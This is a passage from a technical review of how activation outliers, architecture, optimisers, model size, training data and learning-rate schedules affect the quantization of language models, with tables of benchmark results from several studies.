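| Dynamic Tanh instead of normalisation | 73 | 2.216 |
| Gated attention | 2,800 | 1.957 |
| Gated attention and PreAffine | 640 | 1.954 |
| Gated attention and GatedNorm | 430 | 1.951 |
| Linear attention (no softmax) | 510 | 1.933 |

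*PreAffine* multiplies each dimension by a learned factor just before normalisation. The factor can make one entry large at that point, so the stream doesn't need a large value. *GatedNorm* multiplies each normalised entry by a gate between 0 and 1, which lets the model rescale the entries directly.

Suppressing the outliers without a substitute makes the model worse or stops it from training, while adding a gate improves it. This is consistent with the outliers serving a useful function that a gate can serve better. The model with linear attention has no softmax in its attention and no massive activations, but it still has residual sinks. This is evidence against the claim by An and colleagues that softmax is the root cause of outliers.

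The two teams got different results with Dynamic Tanh, which did not hurt performance in the 7-billion-parameter model but raised perplexity by about 29% in Qiu's experiments. One possible explanation is that removing normalisation is harmless only at low learning rates. Qiu's team could train the Dynamic Tanh model only at a rate of 0.0005, about a ninth of the rate for their standard model, whereas the 7-billion-parameter baseline already used 0.0003.

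To test quantization, Qiu and colleagues trained three versions of the 24.6-billion-parameter model, all with gated attention, on 500 billion tokens. The table gives their average scores on 11 benchmarks.

| Version | 16 bits | W4A4 | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gated attention only | 52.71 | 50.89 | 1.82 |
| With PreAffine | 52.99 | 49.84 | 3.15 |
| With GatedNorm | 54.79 | 53.43 | 1.36 |

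PreAffine halved the largest activation, from 1,960 to 988, but increased the quantization loss. It moves the large values from the stream into the normalisation step instead of removing the need for them. GatedNorm reduced the loss by less than half a point on average, though it helped more on MGSM, a set of mathematics problems in several languages, where the loss was 2.9 points instead of 7.4. Most of its advantage in 4 bits comes from its better score in 16 bits. Because the baseline also had gated attention, this test can't measure how much a model of this size gains from losing its massive activations.

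### Normalisation and the optimiser

Outliers form even when the normalisation layers have no learned gains. He and colleagues compared LayerNorm, RMSNorm and a version of RMSNorm without gains in models with 130 million parameters. All three developed outliers, and kurtosis peaked highest in the version without gains. Unequal gains can still make outliers worse, as in LLaMA-13B.

Removing the normalisation before the attention and feed-forward layers worked much better. The researchers call this design the "Outlier Protected" block. To keep training stable, it multiplies each block's output by a factor below 1 before adding it to the residual stream, and limits the attention scores by normalising only the queries and keys. At 1.2 billion parameters, it reached the same perplexity as the standard design (13.9), with kurtosis up to four orders of magnitude lower in some layers.

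The choice of optimiser also affects outliers. Adam, which most developers use, adjusts the step size for each weight separately, so its updates depend on the coordinates used to describe the weights. SOAP rotates those coordinates, applies Adam in the rotated coordinates, and rotates the result back. Switching to SOAP greatly reduced outliers, even in models with standard normalisation.

He and colleagues then quantized versions of OPT-125M to 8 bits. Kurtosis in this table compares whole dimensions. Each change carries over to later models, so the models with a higher learning rate also have no dropout, and the SOAP models have both changes.

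| Block | Training | Kurtosis | 16 bits | 8 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Adam, default | 25.6 | 16.00 | 63.4 |
| Standard | Adam, higher learning rate | 61.4 | 15.40 | 59.0 |
| Standard | the same, with larger ε | 43.6 | 15.19 | 216.2 |
| Standard | SOAP | 5.1 | 14.80 | 16.43 |
| Gated attention | Adam, default | 4.5 | 15.63 | 16.2 |
| Gated attention | Adam, no dropout | 28.8 | 15.08 | 18.7 |
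| Outlier Protected | Adam, default | 3.6 | 15.64 | 16.01 |
| Outlier Protected | SOAP | 1.2 | 14.71 | 14.87 |

(Adam divides each update by a measure of recent gradients plus a small constant, ε. A larger ε makes the step sizes more alike.)

In this table, models with low kurtosis lose little when quantized, but among the models that quantize badly, lower kurtosis does not reliably mean a smaller loss. Enlarging ε lowered kurtosis from 61.4 to 43.6, yet the 8-bit perplexity more than tripled. The figures for these models also vary a lot. The 63.4 in the first row has a standard deviation of 50 across three choices of calibration text, and the 2023 experiments on gated attention gave 21.2 for what should be nearly the same model.

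How well gated attention limits outliers depends on other training choices. Removing dropout improved the gated model in 16 bits but raised its kurtosis from 4.5 to 28.8 and its 8-bit perplexity from 16.2 to 18.7. The Outlier Protected block lost less than 0.75 points under every setting.

He and colleagues also trained models with 7 billion parameters, just above the size at which Dettmers and colleagues saw outliers spread to every layer. Average kurtosis rose above 600 with standard normalisation but peaked below 10 with the Outlier Protected block, and the training loss was about the same. This result, like Cohere's 52-billion-parameter model, shows that a model can pass the supposed threshold without extreme outliers. But the run covered only 6 billion tokens, less than one per parameter, and the researchers did their 8-bit tests only on the 125-million-parameter models. In a longer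 run of a 1.2-billion-parameter model on about 90 billion tokens, kurtosis stayed at least ten times lower than in the standard model.

In *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on one trillion tokens, aiming to make it tolerate 4-bit quantization. They replaced Adam with Muon, an optimiser that updates each weight matrix as a whole, and gave each normalisation layer a single learned factor instead of one per dimension. They also added a learned projection to the embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the model's input. Muon alone does not guarantee that a model will tolerate 4-bit quantization, since it did poorly at 4 bits when Vlassis and colleagues compared six optimisers.

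Developers can also penalise outliers directly. *Mitigating the Impact of Outlier Channels for Language Model Quantization* (2024) describes a 1-billion-parameter model trained on 20 billion tokens with a penalty on the kurtosis of each layer's output. With 4-bit weights and activations, it was competitive with a 16-bit model. But the training also simulated rounding, which the weights adapted to, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of having fewer outliers.

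### Residual connections and large singular values

Matrix multiplication tends to smooth out extreme values because each output is a sum over many inputs, and sums of many independent numbers approach a normal distribution. Ji, Sabanayagam and colleagues (2026), in *The Quantization Benefits of Residual-Free Transformers*, quantify this with *excess kurtosis*, which is kurtosis over individual values minus 3. If a layer mixes d independent dimensions evenly, it divides their excess kurtosis by about d. With 1,024 dimensions, an excess kurtosis of 100 falls to about 0.1.

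A residual connection prevents most of this smoothing because it carries the old values forward unchanged. Even if the block's output is normally distributed and varies as much as the stream, adding it reduces the excess only by a factor of four. A smaller output reduces it less. This calculation explains why outliers persist once they exist, but not how they form.

Ji and colleagues trained transformers with 194 million and 730 million parameters and no residual connections. The activations stayed close to a normal distribution, and with 8-bit weights and low-bit activations, the models kept far more of their accuracy than ordinary transformers. In full precision, they performed slightly worse. The smoothing lasts only if training preserves the even mixing, so the method also needs special starting weights and an optimiser that treats matrices as a whole. Deep networks are hard to train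 without residual connections. An earlier version of the method had trouble with more than 12 layers, but the new models have 24.

Chavan, Lele and colleagues (2026), in *S2D*, trace outliers to the weights instead. A matrix stretches its input by different amounts in different directions, and these amounts are its *singular values*. The largest is the spectral norm, which Cohere's researchers compared in their fp16 and bf16 models. *S2D* measures how much of a layer's largest activation comes from the three directions with the greatest stretching. It does this for CLIP, SigLIP and SigLIP2, three image models with progressively more training.

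| Layer | CLIP | SigLIP | SigLIP2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 2% | 6% |
| 5 | 14% | 89% | 95% |
| 9 | 19% | 14% | 99% |

Three directions produce almost the whole outlier in layers 5 and 9 of SigLIP2, but not in layer 1. Outliers also grow from CLIP to SigLIP2. Chavan and colleagues attribute this growth to longer training with Adam, but the three models also differ in their data and training methods.

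Their remedy, *selective spectral decay*, penalises large singular values more heavily than ordinary weight decay does. For singular values σᵢ, the penalty is

λ/(n + 1) × Σ σᵢⁿ⁺¹

with n greater than 1. Ordinary weight decay corresponds to n = 1, where a singular value twice as large gets twice the downward push. With n = 3, it would get eight times the push. Developers can apply the method while fine-tuning a finished model, so they don't have to train a new one. It raised accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image test, by up to 7% with 4-bit weights and activations. Fine-tuning with Muon removed far less of the outliers that Adam had left behind.

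### What these causes predict for larger models

Little in the do-nothing account depends on the number of parameters. It predicts larger outliers in models with longer contexts, because a sink must outweigh more tokens, but the required score grows only with the logarithm of the number of tokens. Width could matter through the size or number of attention heads. When Sun and colleagues increased the dimensions per head from 8 to 128, the largest activation rose from 291 to 3,818. Using 32 heads instead of 8 tripled the largest activation. Larger models usually have more heads, which could plausibly give them larger outliers. But Llama 2 has 128 dimensions per head at every size, so head size can't explain differences within that series.

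The rescaling account makes a more definite prediction, that outliers grow with the square root of the model's width. To halve the ordinary entries of a vector with d dimensions, a single outlier must be about √(3d) times their size, which is 55 times for 1,024 dimensions and 111 times for 4,096. A model with ten times the parameters is typically little more than twice as wide, so its outliers would be about one and a half times as large. That is less than the twofold to sevenfold growth in the largest activations of the Qwen and Gemma 3 families, though those maxima may be massive activations rather than residual sinks.

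For depth, He and colleagues derive a link between outliers and the similarity of token vectors. With n tokens, d dimensions and activations scaled to a mean square of 1,

n²d × kurtosis + C = T

where C is the sum of squared inner products between different dimensions, and T is the same sum over all pairs of tokens, including each token with itself. T equals nd² if the token vectors are all at right angles and n²d² if they are identical. The highest possible kurtosis therefore rises from d/n to d as the tokens become more alike. In untrained transformers, token vectors grow more similar from layer to layer, which suggests that deeper models should have larger outliers. But C can absorb the increase, and in the trained 1.2-billion-parameter model, kurtosis was highest in layer 2. There the average correlation between tokens exceeded 0.8, so the link with similarity holds, but the link with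 depth does not.

Measurements are mixed on whether longer training enlarges outliers, as both step 4 of the do-nothing account and the singular-value account imply it should. The maximum rose by a third during Ling-mini's training but was lower in a 7-billion-parameter model trained for twice as long. Outliers in the 24.6-billion-parameter model without PreAffine or GatedNorm grew quickly at first, then shrank as the learning rate fell. He et al. likewise found that kurtosis often peaks during training and then declines.

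Most of the evidence that removing outliers in these ways helps quantization comes from small models. Researchers have tested clipped softmax, An's scaling factor and the Outlier Protected block in low precision only at about 125 million parameters, and residual-free transformers only up to 730 million. The 8-bit comparison of gated and ungated attention goes only up to 1.3 billion. The exception is GatedNorm, which was tested at 24.6 billion parameters and reduced the loss from 4-bit quantization by only half a point.

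## Weight-only quantization: do larger models lose less?

Weight-only quantization leaves the activations in 16 bits, so outliers among them can't widen the rounding steps. Larger models usually lose less than smaller models of the same family when the method uses sample text to limit the damage, but some of the largest models still fail badly with plain rounding.

Whether a large quantized model makes better use of memory than a small unquantized one is a separate question.

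### Correcting errors with sample text

Activation outliers can do damage even when only the weights are rounded, because they multiply the errors in the weights. The token in the earlier example has the activations 0.5, −1.2, 0.8 and 60. With the weights 0.4, 0.3, −0.5 and 0.02, the correct output is 0.64. Rounding the weights to 4 bits with absmax gives 0.43, 0.29, −0.5 and 0. The last weight changes by only 0.02, but multiplied by the activation of 60, this becomes an error of 1.2, and the output falls to −0.53.

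Calibrated methods run some text through the model to find out which weight errors matter. Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues (2022), in *GPTQ*, introduced the method that most later studies use as a reference. For a weight matrix W and recorded inputs X, GPTQ looks for quantized weights Ŵ that keep the layer's output close to the original:

minimise ‖WX − ŴX‖²

It rounds the matrix one column at a time. After each column, it adjusts the columns it hasn't rounded yet to make up for the error. If w is the weight it has just rounded, in column q, the remaining weights in that row change by

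δ = −(w − round(w)) / [H⁻¹]_qq × (H⁻¹)_:,q

where H = 2XXᵀ records how the inputs to the remaining columns vary together.

Suppose a row has two weights of 0.4, and both must be rounded to whole numbers. Each input's square averages 1, and the product of the two inputs averages 0.9. Plain rounding turns both weights into 0. GPTQ rounds the first to 0, adds 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36 to the second, and rounds the resulting 0.76 to 1. The second weight ends up further from its original value than with plain rounding, but the average squared error of the output is 0.09 instead of 0.61.

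H depends only on the inputs, so all rows can share most of the calculation. Frantar and colleagues quantized OPT-175B in about four hours on one GPU, using 128 passages of web text.

### OPT and BLOOM in 2022

The table shows how much quantization raised the perplexity of OPT models on Wikipedia text. Both methods used one scale and one offset per row of the weight matrix.

| OPT model | 16-bit perplexity | Plain rounding, 4 bits | GPTQ, 4 bits | GPTQ, 3 bits |
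|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125M | 27.65 | 35% | 12.5% | 95% |
| 350M | 22.00 | 18% | 10.2% | 54% |
| 1.3B | 14.63 | 229% | 5.7% | 43% |
| 2.7B | 12.47 | 36% | 3.2% | 35% |
| 6.7B | 10.86 | 11% | 4.9% | 37% |
| 13B | 10.13 | 12% | 1.8% | 15% |
| 30B | 9.56 | 15% | 0.7% | 7% |
| 66B | 9.34 | 1,078% | 2.2% | 52% |
| 175B | 8.34 | 26% | 0.4% | 4% |

With GPTQ, the loss shrinks by a factor of more than 20 from the smallest model to the largest. The main exception is OPT-66B, which loses seven times as much as OPT-30B at 3 bits. Frantar and colleagues found many "dead" units, which contribute nothing, in its early layers. They suggest that these make the model harder to compress, in which case a flaw in one training run can outweigh a large difference in size.

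BLOOM follows the same trend. At 4 bits, GPTQ raised perplexity by 7.2% at 560 million parameters, 7.7% at 1.1 billion, 7.1% at 1.7 billion, 5.3% at 3 billion, 3.2% at 7.1 billion and 1.2% at 176 billion. At 3 bits, it raised perplexity by 44% at 560 million, 18% at 7.1 billion and 6.5% at 176 billion.

Plain rounding shows no such trend in OPT, where the loss is smallest at 6.7 billion parameters. Rounding to 3 bits ruins nearly every OPT model, but only the largest BLOOM model. Perplexity is 17.4 for BLOOM-7.1B and 571 for BLOOM-176B, compared with 8.64 for BLOOM-176B under GPTQ.

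When Frantar's version of plain rounding is used to quantize BLOOM-176B to 4 bits, LAMBADA accuracy falls only from 67.4% to 66.7%. Cohere's researchers cite a drop of 29.5% for the same model and test. Frantar's version gives each row an offset, which may explain part of the difference because it makes better use of the available integers.

### Qwen3 and newer Llama models

Two studies measured the loss across Alibaba's Qwen3 series. Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization Degradation in Large Language Models*, used GPTQ and 11 benchmarks. They subtracted the score expected from guessing before comparing each model with its 16-bit version:

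share kept = (quantized − guessing) / (16-bit − guessing)

*An Empirical Study of Qwen3 Quantization* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured MMLU accuracy and perplexity on C4. Its 4-bit results in this table come from GPTQ with one scale for every 128 weights, and its 3-bit results come from AWQ, a calibrated method that protects the weights that are multiplied by large activations.

| Qwen3 model | Share lost, 4 bits | Share lost, 3 bits | MMLU points lost, 4 bits | Rise in perplexity, 4 bits | Rise in perplexity, 3 bits |
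|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 29% | 69% | 3.1 | 22% | 187% |
| 1.7B | 19% | 56% | 4.3 | 8% | 69% |
| 4B | 5% | 28% | 2.1 | 1% | 80% |
| 8B | 4% | 19% | 1.3 | 2% | 39% |
| 14B | 2% | 12% | 1.1 | 2% | 27% |
| 32B | not tested | not tested | 0.6 | 2% | 38% |

Larger models lose less on the benchmarks, particularly at 3 bits. The trend in perplexity is weaker. At 4 bits, perplexity rises by 0.2 at every size from 4 to 32 billion parameters, and at 3 bits it rises more for the largest model than for the 14-billion-parameter one. Size also stops helping at 2 bits, where Zhou and colleagues found that no model kept more than 8.4% of its performance.

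Drops in raw accuracy can understate the damage to small models. At 3 bits, Qwen3-0.6B lost 20.7 points on MMLU and Qwen3-1.7B lost 24.4. But Qwen3-0.6B ended at 26.4%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing, so its score could hardly have fallen further, and its smaller drop doesn't show that it is more robust.

Results for Meta's Llama 3.1 models also depend on the test. Zhou and colleagues cite an experiment with 3-bit GPTQ in which average accuracy fell by 14.5 points at 8 billion parameters but only 2.0 at 70 billion. *Is (Selective) Round-To-Nearest Quantization All You Need?* (2025) reports perplexities that suggest larger models lose more. Compared with 8-bit weights, 4-bit GPTQ raised perplexity by 4.5% at 8 billion parameters, 17% at 70 billion and 14% at 405 billion. Average accuracy in the same comparison fell by 1.1, 0.7 and 0.8 points, which shows little effect of size.

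Other exceptions come from models that researchers trained themselves. In Cohere's models, the loss from 4-bit quantization grew with size up to 13 billion parameters, then fell at 52 billion. Ji and colleagues found that quantization hurt their standard transformer more at 730 million parameters than at 194 million, although most of their tests also rounded the activations.

### Reasoning models

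Reasoning models write out long chains of intermediate steps, so small errors have more chances to add up. *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested models that DeepSeek made by training Qwen models on the output of its reasoning model R1. The table shows average accuracy on five mathematics, science and programming benchmarks, and the change in points after quantization.

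| Parameters | 16 bits | AWQ, 4 bits | GPTQ, 4 bits | AWQ, 3 bits | GPTQ, 3 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 48.7% | −1.4 | −2.1 | −16.6 | −10.7 |
| 7B | 63.3% | −1.1 | +0.6 | −6.8 | −4.5 |
| 14B | 71.9% | −1.9 | −1.6 | −5.3 | −2.8 |
| 32B | 74.5% | −0.8 | −1.8 | −3.2 | −4.8 |

At 4 bits, there is no clear trend with model size. At 3 bits, the smallest model loses the most with both AWQ and GPTQ, but the pattern among the larger models depends on the method. From 7 to 32 billion parameters, the loss halves with AWQ, but with GPTQ it is about the same at both sizes and smaller at 14 billion. More than half of GPTQ's loss at 32 billion comes from one programming benchmark, where accuracy fell from 54.9% to 41.0%.

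Training affects the loss here too. On a set of 120 competition problems, 3-bit weights lowered the score of DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter model by about 10 points. QwQ-32B, a model of the same size that Alibaba trained with reinforcement learning, lost 15 points.

### When plain rounding is enough

The gap between plain rounding and calibrated methods is small at 4 bits for many models and large at 3 bits. For models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, Zhou and colleagues found that the median extra performance loss from using 3 bits instead of 4 was 43.7 percentage points with plain rounding, 12.7 with GPTQ, 10.8 with AWQ and 5.9 with SpQR, which stores the most sensitive weights at higher precision. For Qwen3-8B at 3 bits, switching from plain rounding to SpQR raised the share of performance kept from 38% to 91%. Keeping plain rounding but moving to the 14-billion-parameter model raised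 it only to 64%.

A large model can still need calibration when quantized to 4 bits. Zheng and colleagues found that plain rounding more than tripled the perplexity of Qwen3-32B, from 10.8 to 35.0, while GPTQ with the same kind of row scales kept it at 11.4. MMLU accuracy fell by only 2.8 points with plain rounding, so anyone testing only on MMLU would have missed most of the damage. Yet *Is (Selective) Round-To-Nearest Quantization All You Need?* found that plain 4-bit rounding of Llama 3.1 405B performed about as well as GPTQ, AWQ and the unquantized model, though plain rounding did worse than the calibrated methods on the smaller Llama models.

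Outliers explain some of the failures. Dettmers and Zettlemoyer (2022), in *The case for 4-bit precision*, ran more than 35,000 experiments on models with 19 million to 176 billion parameters, using 16-bit activations and quantization methods that need no sample text. With 3-bit weights, the largest models in the OPT family and EleutherAI's Pythia family scored close to random guessing, while GPT-2 and BLOOM remained stable. Keeping the weights for the 2% most prominent outlier dimensions in 16 bits made OPT and Pythia more stable. This fits the worked example, in which a tiny weight error becomes serious when multiplied by a large activation.

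BLOOM-176B performed well at 3 bits in these experiments but very poorly in Frantar's test of plain rounding. Dettmers and Zettlemoyer gave each small block of weights its own scale, which limits how many weights share a coarse rounding step and may explain the difference.

### A large model in 4 bits or a small one in 16

Dettmers and Zettlemoyer mainly asked which precision gives the best accuracy for a fixed amount of memory. The memory the weights need is roughly the number of parameters times the bits per parameter, so a 4-bit model can have four times as many parameters as a 16-bit model in the same memory. Across their experiments, lowering the precision to 4 bits improved accuracy for a given amount of memory, because the extra parameters helped more than the rounding errors hurt. Going down to 3 bits made accuracy worse, except in BLOOM-176B, where 3 bits did slightly but not significantly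 better.

They also found that the curves of accuracy against total bits were almost parallel for different precisions, except at 3 bits, so the loss from 4-bit rounding was roughly the same at every model size. Four bits can therefore be the best choice even if larger models tolerate quantization no better than smaller ones.

A larger OPT model in 4 bits can have lower perplexity than a smaller one in 16 bits that needs similar memory. OPT-30B with 4-bit GPTQ needs about 15 gigabytes for its weights and has a perplexity of 9.63, while OPT-6.7B in 16 bits needs about 13 gigabytes and has a perplexity of 10.86. But this advantage depends on the quantization method. With plain 4-bit rounding, OPT-175B has a perplexity of 10.54, worse than OPT-13B in 16 bits (10.13), despite taking up more than three times the memory.

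The advantage of large quantized models also holds for newer models. Liu and colleagues compared DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter model in 3 bits with its 7-billion-parameter model in 16 bits, which takes up about the same memory. On LiveCodeBench, a programming test, the larger model scored 52% with AWQ and the smaller one 35%. 3-bit GPTQ lowered the larger model's average score across all five benchmarks by 4.8 points, but the model still led the smaller one by more than 6 points. *Towards Reasoning Ability of Small Language Models* (2025) found that Qwen2.5-14B in 4 bits beat the unquantized 7-billion-parameter version while using about a third of the GPU resources.

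The best precision is not always 4 bits. Dettmers and Zettlemoyer found that, with one scale for every 64 weights, 2-bit GPTQ gave a lower perplexity than plain 3-bit rounding (9.18 against 9.99), so better methods could move the optimum lower. *Reliability Scaling Laws for Quantized Large Language Models* (2026) compared reliability with total model bits and again found the peak at 4-bit precision.

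For reasoning models, counting only the memory used by the weights can be misleading. A model also stores the keys and values of earlier tokens in a KV cache, which grows with the length of the answer and the number of answers generated at once. According to *Not All Bits Are Equal* (2025), the weights of Qwen3-4B take up 2.5 to 7.5 gigabytes depending on precision, while its cache can take up 0.3 to 66 gigabytes. *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (2026) found that 3-bit weights also led to longer chains of reasoning, especially in smaller models, which adds to the advantage of larger ones.

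### Does redundancy protect larger models?

A common explanation for why larger models tolerate quantization better is that they are more redundant. If k parts of a model compute the same quantity with independent rounding errors, averaging them keeps the quantity and divides the typical error by √k. Extra width alone doesn't help, because when a layer adds up more unrelated terms, the useful sum and the error both grow with the square root of the number of terms, so their ratio stays the same.

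Pruning, which removes weights altogether, provides indirect evidence. *Train Large, Then Compress* (2020) reported that larger RoBERTa models could lose a greater share of their weights without much harm to accuracy. But all the models trained for the same amount of time, so the larger ones completed fewer training steps. They may have had more spare capacity partly because they had learned less.

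Zhou and colleagues looked at how errors build up inside Qwen3. They describe the error relative to the signal, R, with

R after the layer ≈ G × R before the layer + Q

where Q is the new error from rounding that layer's weights and G is the factor by which the layer amplifies earlier errors. If every layer adds the same Q, the total after 30 layers is 30Q when G is 1 and 66Q when G is 1.05. In 3 bits, the smaller Qwen3 models amplified errors through many of their middle layers, while the larger ones mostly passed them on unchanged or reduced them slightly. Larger models also tended to have a smaller Q. Redundancy could produce both effects, but the experiment didn't test for it directly.

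Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) found in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* that larger models can be worse at compensating for damage. They studied Pythia models on sentences with two names, where the model must predict the name that hasn't been repeated. Certain attention heads raise the correct name's score. When they disabled enough of these heads to remove 0.5 from its lead over the other name, the rest of the 410-million-parameter model made up the whole difference. In the 12-billion-parameter model, 0.38 of the loss remained. When they rounded the heads' weights to 4 bits, the share of the damage that reached the output rose from 55% in the smallest model to 91% in the largest, with some variation in between.

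This is evidence against larger models having a general ability to repair errors, but it covers one narrow task, and Gupta and colleagues quantized only the heads involved. They also compared similar amounts of damage, which leaves out any advantage larger models have from being damaged less in the first place.

If redundancy does protect a model, thorough training might reduce that protection. Zheng and colleagues suggest this is why 3-bit AWQ raised the perplexity of Qwen3-8B's base version from 10.4 to 23.8, but that of the older LLaMA3-8B only from 9.2 to 11.6. They didn't measure redundancy, however. The 23.8 figure also comes from a test with a separate scale for each group of 128 weights, which should reduce rounding errors, yet the same model's perplexity was only 14.4 with one scale per row. A problem with the grouped version of AWQ could therefore account for much of the apparent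 difference between the two models.

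## Training data or learning-rate decay: two accounts of growing quantization loss

Developers now train language models on far more text than they did a few years ago. In 2024, two research teams reported that longer training makes models harder to quantize. Because larger models are often trained on more text, an effect of the text could be mistaken for an effect of size. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues disputed the teams' finding in 2025. They attributed most of the extra loss to the *learning rate*, which sets how far each training step moves the weights and which developers lower towards the end of training. All three teams mainly studied weight-only quantization with GPTQ.

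### Two formulas for the loss

Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, trained models with 30, 60, 110 and 220 million parameters on 1.5 to 26 billion tokens, then quantized the weights. Their most heavily trained models saw nearly 1,000 tokens per parameter, about half the ratio for Meta's Llama 3 8B. At every size, quantization loss grew with the amount of training text. Given the same text, larger models lost less. The researchers fitted a formula to these results:

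quantization loss = C × D^0.507 / N^0.344 × e^(−P/0.591)

Here D is the number of training tokens, N the number of parameters excluding the token embeddings, P the number of bits per weight, and C a constant. The loss is the increase in the logarithm of perplexity. Doubling the number of training tokens multiplies the loss by 1.42, doubling the number of parameters multiplies it by 0.79, and removing one bit per weight multiplies it by 5.4. The same pattern appeared with AWQ and plain rounding, though the constants changed.

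Ouyang, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Low-Bit Quantization Favors Undertrained LLMs*, used larger models that already existed. EleutherAI had released copies of its Pythia models, called checkpoints, from many points in training. Ouyang's team took 20 checkpoints from each of six models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters. The last checkpoint in each series had seen 206 billion tokens. After quantizing them all to 2, 3 and 4 bits, the team arrived at a similar formula:

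quantization loss = 0.017 × D^0.525 / (N^0.226 × P^5.50)

The two formulas nearly agree on how the amount of training text affects quantization loss, but they differ more on the effect of model size. Doubling the parameters reduces the loss by 21% in Kumar's formula and by 15% in Ouyang's. Kumar and colleagues warn that the constants in such formulas depend on the architecture and the data, and that only the trends are likely to carry over to other models.

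### A model ten times larger

For a model with 1 billion parameters, trained on 100 billion tokens, Ouyang's formula predicts that quantizing to 4 bits adds 0.046 to the loss, which raises perplexity by 4.7%. The table shows how this increase changes when the model is ten times larger.

| Change | Kumar's exponents | Ouyang's exponents | Predicted loss (Ouyang) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten times the parameters, same text | × 0.45 | × 0.59 | 0.027 |
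| Ten times the parameters, ten times the text | × 1.46 | × 1.99 | 0.091 |

If a model ten times as large trains on the same amount of text, its quantization loss is 10^−0.344, or 0.45, times the smaller model's by Kumar's exponents. If it trains on ten times as much text, the ratio is 10^(0.507 − 0.344), or 1.46, because the effect of the extra text outweighs the effect of size. The two models lose the same amount if the larger one trains on 4.8 times as much text by Kumar's formula, or 2.7 times by Ouyang's, and the larger one loses more if it trains on more text than that.

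Both formulas therefore predict that larger models are easier to quantize when the amount of training text is fixed, and harder when it grows in proportion to the parameters. Kumar and colleagues describe the quantization loss as depending approximately on the ratio of tokens to parameters, but under their exponents, a tenfold increase in both, which leaves that ratio unchanged, raises the loss by nearly half.

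The formulas also imply that extra text can eventually harm a quantized model, because each additional token improves the unquantized model a little less than the one before, while the quantization loss keeps growing. Kumar's team saw this happen in its smallest model at low precision. According to the team's formula, a model with ten times the parameters can use only about 2.2 times as much text before more text starts to harm it, whereas one additional bit of precision allows about 5.4 times as much.

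Predictions for very large models are much less certain. Ouyang and colleagues estimate that a 405-billion-parameter model would reach a 4-bit quantization loss of 0.2 after training on 48 trillion tokens. Their combined formula gives about 22 trillion, presumably because the first estimate comes from a separate fit to the 4-bit results. Both figures extrapolate from models with at most 12 billion parameters, trained on at most 206 billion tokens.

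Llama 3 is harder to quantize than Llama 2, which fits the data account. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) gives 1.8 trillion training tokens for Llama 2 7B and 15 trillion for Llama 3 8B. Both formulas predict nearly three times as much quantization loss for the newer model. But Meta also changed the vocabulary and the mix of training text, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the amount of training data.

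### Why longer training might make weights fragile

Kumar's team suggests that a model packs more information into its weights as it sees more text, so the same rounding error destroys more of it. Springer and colleagues derived this effect mathematically for a two-layer linear network. This network learns the features of its data one at a time, starting with the strongest. Learning a feature of strength σ lowers the squared error by σ². But if every weight has random noise with variance γ², the new feature also adds at least 2dγ²σ to the error, where d is the width of the network.

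Suppose 2dγ² is 0.1. Learning a feature of strength 1 removes 1 from the error, while noise adds only 0.1. A feature of strength 0.05, learned late in training, removes 0.0025, but noise adds 0.005. Learning it therefore increases the noisy network's error, even though it reduces the error of the network without noise.

Ouyang and colleagues suggest a different reason. Early in training, weights change a lot between checkpoints, so the model has to work despite those changes. Later the weights barely move, and rounding can push them well outside the range of their recent values. But they could also barely move because the learning rate has become small, which is Catalan-Tatjer's team's explanation for the growing quantization loss.

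### Learning rates in open training runs

Developers usually raise the learning rate briefly at the start of training and then lower it on a schedule. A *cosine* schedule lowers it gradually over almost the whole run. A *warmup–stable–decay* (WSD) schedule keeps it constant for most of the run and lowers it steeply at the end.

Later Pythia checkpoints had been trained on more text, but they also had a lower learning rate because the models used a cosine schedule. *When Flat Minima Fail* (Armstrong, 2026) reports that Pythia-160M's learning rate was 91% of its maximum after 30,000 steps and 29% after 100,000. In Ouyang's formula, the whole increase in quantization loss over that period comes from the additional text. Kumar's data do not have this particular problem, because every model completed its own schedule. Kumar's team got the same result when it repeated the experiment on its smallest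 model with a linear schedule, but that schedule also lowers the rate over almost the entire run.

To separate the two effects, Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues tracked quantization error during the training of six open model families, with up to 32 billion parameters and trained on up to 15 trillion tokens. They measured error as the percentage increase in loss after quantization.

The clearest case is SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model that Hugging Face trained with a WSD schedule on 11 trillion tokens. Its 4-bit error rose quickly at first, then stayed nearly flat until about 10 trillion tokens, while the learning rate was constant. The error rose sharply when the learning rate began to fall. Kumar's formula predicts that the error should triple between 1 and 10 trillion tokens, regardless of the schedule.

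The pattern also appears in larger models. The Allen Institute for AI trained OLMo2 models with 1, 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters on 4 to 6 trillion tokens. At all four sizes, the 3-bit quantization error grew gradually during a slow cosine decay of the learning rate and then sharply during a short, steep decay at the end. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues plotted these errors but did not analyse whether they grow or shrink with model size.

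The figure of 15 trillion tokens comes from Apertus 8B, which is weak evidence. Its errors were large and erratic from the start, possibly because of numerical problems in the weights or in the quantization. They still increased as the learning rate fell.

More training can even reduce quantization error. After its main training, SmolLM3 went through several further stages. Training on longer texts lowered the 3-bit error, training on reasoning raised it considerably, and two stages that taught the model to follow instructions and preferences lowered it again. The total amount of training text increased throughout, so it can't explain why the error both rose and fell.

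However, SmolLM3's flat curve covers only the period before the learning rate fell. Hardly anyone would use a model from that stage, because the final decay greatly improves its predictions. Hugging Face lowered the rate only once, near the end of training. If it had done so after 1 trillion tokens, the finished model might have had a smaller quantization error than the one trained on 11 trillion. Testing this requires several finished models that differ only in how long they trained.

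### Changing one training setting at a time

Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues ran that test with a 160-million-parameter model. They trained it at a constant learning rate on up to 100 billion tokens and lowered the rate to zero from six points along the way. The six resulting models were trained on between about 10 and 100 billion tokens, yet they had similar 4-bit quantization errors. Kumar's formula predicts that the model trained on the most tokens should have about three times the error of the one trained on the fewest.

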